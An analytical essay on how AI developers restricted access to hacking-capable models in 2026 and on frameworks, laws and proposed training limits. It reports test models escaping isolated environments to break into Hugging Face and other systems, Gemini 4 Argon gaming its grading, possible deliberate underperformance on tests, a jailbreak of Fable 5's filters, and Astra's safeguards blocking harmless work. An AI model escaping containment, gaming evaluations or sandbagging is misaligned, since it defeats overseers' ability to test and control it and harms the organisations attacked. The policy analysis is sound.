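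The best evidence comes from Mozilla, which found 271 flaws in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Since the two versions of Firefox are so close, the new model probably explains much of the difference, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. More importantly, Mozilla fixed all 271 flaws.

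The partners' total of 10,000 is probably too high if they relied on the model's own ratings. Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious.

Open-source maintainers benefited less than the companies. They have patched only a small share of the flaws reported to them, and by late May some had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

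In June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO and the EU's cyber security agency had also received access.

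### Fable and Mythos, two versions of one model

In the same June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos publicly, and that as far as it knew, nobody else had. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that Anthropic described the model as similar in ability to Mythos Preview. Filters blocked requests about hacking and dangerous biology. A small group of trusted organisations got the same model without the strict filters, under the name Mythos 5.

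On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to the model. The company could comply only by suspending it for everyone. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had reportedly found a jailbreak that made Fable 5 help with hacking. Anthropic objected that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that Fable's safeguards were much more effective than those of any earlier model.

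The Center for AI Safety's reply is convincing. Anthropic had judged the unfiltered model too dangerous to release, so if people can easily get past the filter, the public version carries much of the same risk. Even the best filter anyone has built may not be good enough for the model behind it. It remains unclear how easy the jailbreak was to use and whether any criminal used it.

Access to Mythos 5 had resumed by 21 August, when Anthropic began offering it in a more limited form. Business customers could run it inside Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's own code and returns a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they could not give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer than direct access, because a user who receives only a patch can't ask for an attack.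 A list of flaws is still useful to an attacker who has obtained someone else's code, so the tool's safety depends on customers scanning only code they own.

Anthropic widened direct access in October, when it set up three tiers for security professionals, and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. On 9 November it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, again as one underlying model with two levels of access. By then an organisation's options were roughly these:

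| Who | What they could use |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Fable 5.2, with strong filters for hacking and biology |
| Business customers of Claude Security | Flaw reports and patches from a Mythos model, without direct access to it |
| Vetted security professionals | Anthropic's strongest models with fewer blocks, in three tiers |
| Organisations in cyber security or biomedical research | Mythos 5.2, if Anthropic approved their application |

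With these options, a developer can decide separately who gets which kind of access, instead of making one decision about the whole model. It can let a hospital scan its own software with the model in August and wait until October to decide whether a professional hacker should get direct access. But it has to make many more judgements about people, and a mistake in vetting gives an attacker the unfiltered model.

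### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI's decisions about its next model followed an attack by its own systems. The agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 consisted of models OpenAI was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. They escaped from an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week later. The company then paused the training of new models for two weeks.

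Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's tests showed that it was better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August the company announced that it could not rule out a "critical" level of ability, the highest in its safety policy. It paused internal uses of Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules but continued other work on the model (Muncaster, 2026, *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*). These rules included isolated test environments, limited network access and monitors that read the model's reasoning and can interrupt it.

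After extra weeks of testing, OpenAI had decided by 1 September that Astra reached the critical level, the first of its models to do so. In one test, built around 20 known flaws, Astra also found two unknown ones and used them together in an attack. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards during those weeks and now considered them sufficient, so it released the model. Astra was public by 4 September, when *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered the launch.

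OpenAI gave ordinary users a version of Astra that refuses or interrupts hacking work. Only a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect important infrastructure, got the model's full abilities. OpenAI would not name the companies. It plans to admit more testers once it is confident that Astra helps defenders without helping attackers too much.

In one evaluation, Astra refused 91.5% of improper hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that succeeded fell from 41% to 8.5%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again, and OpenAI can ban someone who keeps trying. The refusal rate also leaves out the separate monitors, so it gives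 only a rough idea of how hard Astra is to misuse.

The safeguards also interfere with legitimate work. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards may mistakenly stop harmless tasks, including long tasks unrelated to security. In ChatGPT, a user can review the flagged step, but when a program uses Astra through the API, the task ends. OpenAI admitted that the limits would prevent some organisations from repairing their own systems.

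The rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described began the same month Astra came out, but the NCSC has not publicly connected the two.

On 30 September, Google announced that it would keep Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for now (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), published two weeks later, describes tests of the model's own behaviour. Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring when researchers tempted it to, but in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. These results provide little evidence of how much Argon would help a criminal, which is needed to judge the restriction as a measure against misuse.

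The Hugging Face attack also shows a limit of any release policy. Withholding a model reduces misuse by the public, but its developer still has to run it to test it, and the model can do harm during the test. One of the models responsible for the attack was not available to anyone outside OpenAI. The company had switched off its normal safeguards for the test, and believes they would have prevented the attack. Anthropic had a similar problem in July, when three Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and broke into other organisations' systems.

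### What Anthropic disclosed in September and November

Anthropic also paused some training over the summer. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to slow down. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after the July incidents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set security criteria before going back.

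On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive disclosed three further decisions in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They concern different stages of a model's life and were made for different reasons.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | The classifiers were not good enough for more capable models |
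| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | While testing continued | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment |

News reports often confused the six-week training delay with the pause on general release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the six weeks as a postponed release, although it quotes Amodei's separate passage about the classifiers. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) makes a similar mistake in its headline, but its text describes a delay in training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) distinguishes the two. The difference matters because the six weeks apply to a model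 that did not exist yet, while the pause on general release has no fixed end.

The release pause is the more relevant decision for misuse. Anthropic had found that its classifiers were not keeping up with its models, which is what the government suspected about Fable 5 in June. Amodei names a condition for ending the pause, which is better than an open-ended appeal to caution. But outsiders will struggle to tell when the classifiers are good enough unless Anthropic publishes the standard and the test results.

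The pretraining delay is harder to assess. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, but suspects that this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the later training run can presumably start with better methods and make up most of the lost time.

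StanislavKrym shared the passage on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). One commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would now use its computing power for later stages of training. Kaplan's loss curve gives this some support by showing that Anthropic had a new base model to work on in November. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would be a reckless public lie because an employee could expose it.

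Neither objection applies to the security argument. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so it makes sense to improve security before the weights exist. Six weeks may be worthwhile for that purpose even if the model arrives only three days later than it would have. Whether they are depends on whether the weights are harder to steal in January than they were in November, which only Anthropic and its outside evaluators can know.

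### Is restriction marketing?

Critics called OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 a publicity stunt, and the companies of 2026 have much more to gain from such publicity. The Next Web notes that Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock-market listing on 1 June, eight days before it launched Fable 5. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning of Amodei's November essay. OpenAI regards defensive security as a critical source of revenue, according to Forlini, and news that a model is too dangerous for the public is good advertising for a product that finds security flaws.

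Fable 5 would not help develop frontier language models, a restriction that clearly benefited Anthropic. It sent such requests to a weaker model, and at first users couldn't see when this happened. Anthropic cited the danger of AI development speeding up too much, but critics suspected that it didn't want to help its competitors. After protests, the company made the restriction visible.

A restriction can be both profitable and justified, so a profit motive doesn't settle whether it was justified. If the claims about Mythos Preview had been only marketing, outsiders with access should have found an ordinary model. AISI, which has no product to sell, found that it was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, and Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found with the model. Anthropic published most of the partners' other results and could choose the flattering ones,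 but these two are enough to show that the ability was real.

It is unclear whether Anthropic had to withhold Mythos Preview. OpenAI began selling the comparable GPT-5.5 with filters in April, and Britain's review of the year to the end of August found no rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. This suggests that a filtered release of Mythos Preview in April might not have led to disaster either. The evidence is weak, because attackers may need many months to learn to use a new model and Mythos Preview may have been better than GPT-5.5 at building complete attacks. The jailbreak of Fable 5 also suggests that filters might not have been enough to prevent misuse.

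Nick Mo, who runs Ridge Security Technology, raised a different objection when OpenAI paused work on Astra. He told Muncaster that open-weight models already had similar abilities, so limiting access hindered legitimate users. This was an exaggeration in August, because the open models tested in July were still well behind Mythos Preview at building exploits. GLM-5.3 reportedly closed that gap a few weeks later, so Mo's argument was much stronger by the end of September.

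The complaint that restricted access favours large firms is partly right. Most of the first named partners were among the world's biggest technology companies, and their contracts limited what they could tell others. In May, Representative Josh Gottheimer wrote to Amodei that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. The limits were easy to correct, and Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its policy on sharing findings amid this pressure.

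However, favouring large software makers differs from favouring large organisations in general. When Microsoft or Mozilla repairs a flaw, every small business that installs the update is safer. A bank that uses early access to check its own systems protects mainly itself and its customers, while a small competitor has to wait. On this reasoning, the makers of widely used software have the best claim to early access, and Anthropic's preference for partners whose failure would affect over 100 million people is easier to defend than selecting its biggest customers would be.

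Trusted users may also use a restricted model for attacks. The Center for AI Safety cites a *Financial Times* report that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model for cyberattacks. If that is correct, the restriction gave a temporary advantage to one government's hackers as well as to the people repairing software. Some Americans may welcome this, but a company that justifies early access as a help to defenders should count offensive use separately.

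John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, told Muncaster that the Astra pause showed AI companies could not be trusted to police themselves. Events in 2026 partly support him. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after writing that nobody had adequate safeguards for such a model, and OpenAI took a week to notice that its own models had broken into another company. Both companies later held back models or training at some cost to themselves. But the public learned of Anthropic's summer pause only after the fact, and the names of the companies with full access to Astra are still secret.

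## Company frameworks and laws that tie release to expected capability

OpenAI paused some internal uses of Astra in August 2026 because it couldn't rule out a "critical" level of hacking ability, which it had defined in its safety policy before the model existed. Such policies commit a developer before it has a finished model to sell. Several laws now require them. By November, the leading companies were also discussing limits on training.

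### How a rule turns a forecast into an obligation

A complete rule has four parts:

- A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which stronger safeguards become compulsory.
- A test estimates how close a model is to that level.
- A safety margin allows for progress before the next test.
- A required safeguard, such as a filter or better protection of the weights, has to be ready when a model crosses the threshold.

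Suppose a developer wants safeguards in place before its models can complete 40-hour hacking tasks half the time. It tests every six months, and the length of task its models can complete doubles every eight months, as AISI estimated for frontier models in 2025. Over six months, the length grows by a factor of 2^(6/8), or 1.68, so the developer has to act when a test shows 40/1.68, or about 24 hours. More generally:

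alarm level = T / (g × 2^((i + s)/d))

- T is the threshold.
- i is the number of months between tests.
- s is the number of months needed to build the safeguards.
- d is the doubling time in months.
- g is the factor by which testers underestimate what an attacker could get out of the model.

If the safeguards take four months to build, the alarm level falls to 17 hours. If attackers can also get twice as much out of the model as the testers did, it falls to about 8 hours, a fifth of the threshold. The developer chooses T and i and can estimate s from experience, but must forecast d and more or less guess g.

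Developers save the expensive tests, such as simulated attacks, for models that may be near a threshold. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparing benchmark scores is usually enough to clear a model well behind the frontier. But this comparison can miss a new kind of ability. For instance, a model that helps people with laboratory work in a new way may need thorough testing even if its general scores are unremarkable.

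### The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three companies have revised their frameworks several times. The table gives one threshold from each and the testing schedule from an early version. "Effective compute" is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

| Framework | Example of a threshold | Early testing schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Significantly helping people "with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons such as biological ones | Every fourfold rise in effective compute |
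| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats | Every doubling |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Enough help with high-impact cyber attacks to add severe expected harm | Every sixfold rise |

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms raise effective compute sixfold a year. At that rate, algorithms alone would double effective compute in under five months and quadruple it in about nine. Anthropic and Google therefore also set time limits, originally three months, to catch improvements made after the main training run.

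Each threshold describes what people could do with a model, but the tests measure things like exam answers and success in exercises. The companies therefore rely on a forecast even when they have test results, because someone has to judge what score would mean real help to an attacker.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set its warning thresholds low enough to leave a sixfold buffer in effective compute. The 2024 version had testers make "informal forecasts" of whether further training or better elicitation would change the results before the next round. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind, arguing that one company's pause achieves little if other companies continue. The new version relies more on regular risk reports and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. This approach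 is more realistic about competition, but it leaves more to the company's judgement when the company has the most to gain from a release.

OpenAI's 2025 framework compares the help a model gives with the tools people had in 2021. Because this baseline is fixed, small increases in risk add up and eventually cross the threshold, even if each is minor compared with the previous model. OpenAI requires safeguards before release at the "high" level, and during development as well at the "critical" level. A developer can delay releasing a finished model until it has been tested, but has to forecast whether a model might become critical during training.

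OpenAI may also relax its requirements if a competitor releases a "high" model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change and judges that it won't add meaningfully to the overall risk. This rule explicitly uses marginal risk, and it allows the least careful developer to affect everyone's safeguards.

Google DeepMind's framework has the most explicit safety margin. Its early-warning tests have an "alert threshold", set low enough to flag a model that could reach a critical capability level before the next tests. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level.

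### Laws in Europe, California and New York

The laws mostly make developers write and follow such frameworks, and leave the thresholds to them.

| Rule | What it covers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, and others that the European Commission designates | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation |
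| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Most large developers comply with the AI Act by following a Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories divide each major risk into tiers based on what a model can do. They also have to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have already reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and signatories have to explain their assumptions.

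The Code is the only one of these rules that requires a written forecast, although the others also use forecasts. It also requires safety margins that allow for improvements after testing (d in the formula above) and for poor elicitation (g). A signatory may release a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable.

However, developers define the tiers themselves, and the Code sets no penalty for badly wrong forecasts. Developers send their estimates to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish them in full. Outsiders may therefore never learn which companies forecast well, although a few years of these estimates would be a better record than most expert surveys.

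SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, imposes reporting requirements on large developers but doesn't forbid the release of any model. They must publish a framework that explains how they set and test their thresholds, and a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

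SB 53's strongest provision fines a developer that breaks its own framework, which makes its voluntary thresholds enforceable. But the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Precise thresholds are also riskier for the developer than vague ones, because a prosecutor can more easily show that it broke them. A developer with billions in revenue can easily afford a $1 million fine, so the law probably depends more on embarrassment than on the money.

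New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill would have gone further than California's law by prohibiting the release of frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The amended act is due to take effect in January 2027 and requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

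### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four commitments:

1. The developer monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keeps them from breaking into other systems.
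2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The Accord has no penalties and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarised its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start". The Accord's text says it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law.

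None of the four commitments sets a capability level at which a company must withhold a model. An auditor could confirm that a company's monitoring works perfectly and still have no basis for objecting to its releases. The outside audit would be more useful if it also covered the safety margins, since a developer under commercial pressure can easily persuade itself that its next model won't be much better.

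The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said discussing limits based on perplexity could serve this purpose.

### Training compute as a legal trigger

Lawmakers use training compute because a developer can calculate it before training begins. For example, a model with 700 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 700 billion × 14 trillion operations, or 5.9 × 10²⁵. The EU would presume that this model poses systemic risk, but California wouldn't count it as a frontier model. The AI Act requires a developer to give notice within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the EU's threshold, so the duty can apply before the model exists.

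Compute was always a rough proxy for capability, and it has become a worse one. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with under 10²⁶ operations. California's per-model reporting duty would not apply to a model below that threshold, however capable it was. Because Anthropic said "most", it presumably has models above the threshold and still needs a published framework. The law would not apply at all to a developer that kept every model below the threshold.

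After one year at the sixfold rate, a developer could match a 10²⁶-operation model with about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and after two years with about 2.8 × 10²⁴. At that rate, a developer could match a model that just met California's definition in January 2026 while staying below the EU's limit by about April 2027. The rate is very uncertain, but as long as algorithms improve at all, developers can train more capable models below a fixed threshold each year.

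A training-compute threshold can also miss models that are dangerous in one particular area. DeepSeek-R1 beat the average human expert on the Virology Capabilities Test after training that took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of the EU's threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk. From 2027, a California agency must recommend updates to that state's definitions each year.

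Lowering the threshold regularly would help, but it would also bring in more small developers with harmless models. I expect a trigger based on the company's size to last longer than one based on the model, because a large developer stays large however it trains its models.

### Common limits based on loss

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" for their models, based on perplexity and other measurements. No developer would cross the first limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that OpenAI's essay names no outside body to verify compliance.

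The main worry behind the proposal is losing control of AI systems, but a limit would also affect misuse. If no company trains a stronger model for six months, defenders get six more months to prepare before criminals can use one.

Loss suits a limit because developers can predict it before training, but they can't yet compare it between companies. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if a file has a total loss of 900, splitting it into 1,300 tokens instead of 1,000 would lower the loss per token from 0.90 to 0.69, which is inside the range where OpenAI expects "transformative" abilities. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, and OpenAI staff replied that such adjustments are easy.

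The companies also test on different private code. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They are more worried about gaming, because a developer under a limit benefits from making its model look worse. For example, a model that never outputs the letter Z would have infinite loss but still be very capable.

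A company could also inflate a model's measured loss more subtly, by training it to give the right token a probability of one in a million at 1% of positions. Those positions alone would add 0.138 to the average loss, so a model with a true loss of 0.66 would measure about 0.79. Auditors could look for this in the training data and code, or briefly retrain the model to recover the hidden ability. But a company can have honest reasons to change its tokenizer or training objective, so the auditors would have to decide which changes count as cheating.

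### Progress that a loss limit doesn't stop

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss, as OpenAI's o1 showed. Kaplan warns that if a limit covers only pretraining, companies will put more into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone.

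A broad capability index, like the one Kaplan published alongside Anthropic's loss curve, reflects these gains too, but a developer gets the score only after building the model, and the score depends on how hard the testers tried. A limit could use predicted loss to determine whether a training run may start, and measured capability to determine what the company may do with the model.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three further measures: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Outside evaluators would check them, but the public would have to trust the evaluators' conclusions because companies may redact parts of the assessments, as Anthropic did with METR's. METR at least disclosed where the redactions mattered.

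Unused progress is harder to deal with, because researchers would keep finding better algorithms while a limit was in force. At the sixfold rate, six months of this work would have the same effect as about 2.4 times as much compute, and a company could use all of it in its first training run after the limit ended. Someone could also steal the unused algorithms before then.

Larsen and colleagues still favour the limit. A later jump makes the limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more harm than the extra time did good, and there may be no jump if companies raise the limit gradually. They would also restrict work on pretraining algorithms. That would close the gap but require inspectors to monitor ideas and small experiments, which are much easier to hide than a large training run. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute and doubts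 that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

### A waiting period before a model helps build its successor

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers have to slow down so that risk prevention can keep up. The November sequel outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and pacing of the frontier.

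Under the speed limit, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The wait gives testers time with the model before it affects the next one. The rule doesn't require a forecast of what the model can do, but someone still has to decide which models advance the frontier.

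Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls Anthropic's 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate, and supposes for the sake of argument that six generations of Claude remain before AI reaches a critical level. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add at most 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment, and two weeks is long enough to find out whether a company can enforce such a rule on its staff, but not to slow progress much.

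The waiting period also doesn't restrict sales, so a company could release a model to the public on the first day and still comply. The rule therefore can't replace a capability threshold for misuse.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to any self-regulation by the industry and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. A leader gains from a rule that keeps everyone in their current positions. This is a good reason for someone else to set and check the limits, but it doesn't show that the limits are a bad idea.

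### Competition from China

A limit that binds only American companies gives Chinese ones time to catch up. Open Chinese models were about four to seven months behind at hacking in 2026, so a six-month halt could erase most of the lead. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly for this reason. He wants the United States to keep its restrictions on chip exports while seeking an agreement with China on safety. As a small step, the two governments are planning a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

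American developers might lose less of their lead than the lag suggests if Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, because Chinese developers would have no stronger American models to imitate. A trial limit of a few months would provide some evidence about this.

Algorithms that American companies have developed but not used make the problem worse. Stein-Perlman expects that if China stole them, the Americans would probably abandon the limit at once. Security would therefore have to improve before a long limit, or at least along with it.

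### Binding too early and binding too late

A rule that relies on measurement alone takes effect only when a test shows that a model has crossed the threshold. In the earlier example, a model could cross the 40-hour threshold just after a test. Six months would pass before the next test, and the developer would need another four to build safeguards. By then, its models could complete 95-hour tasks. The developer could take a hosted model offline during those four months but couldn't withdraw published weights.

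A safety margin closes this gap only if the forecast it is based on is about right. The table assumes tests every six months and safeguards that are ready to switch on.

| Doubling time the rule assumes | Real doubling time | Alarm level | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 3.6 months | 24 hours | Models can be over the threshold for about 3 months before the next test |
| 3.6 months | 8 months | 13 hours | Safeguards can start about 13 months before they are needed |

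Which mistake is worse depends on the safeguard. A filter that hardly affects ordinary users does little harm if it runs for a year unnecessarily, but withholding a useful model for a year deprives everyone of large benefits, and it achieves almost nothing if people can already do the same harm with open models.

In biology, a rule based on the experts' predictions for the Active Site trial would have imposed restrictions because of help that the trial didn't detect. Using the forecasts for the Virology Capabilities Test would have delayed restrictions until after 2030, even though o3 had already achieved the forecast result.

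Measurements can also miss what a model can do. Even the hardest test may be too easy, as AISI's range was for Astra, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may deliberately underperform. In both cases, a developer that waits for a clear result above the threshold may wait too long, so a rule needs to specify what happens when a test can't rule the ability out.
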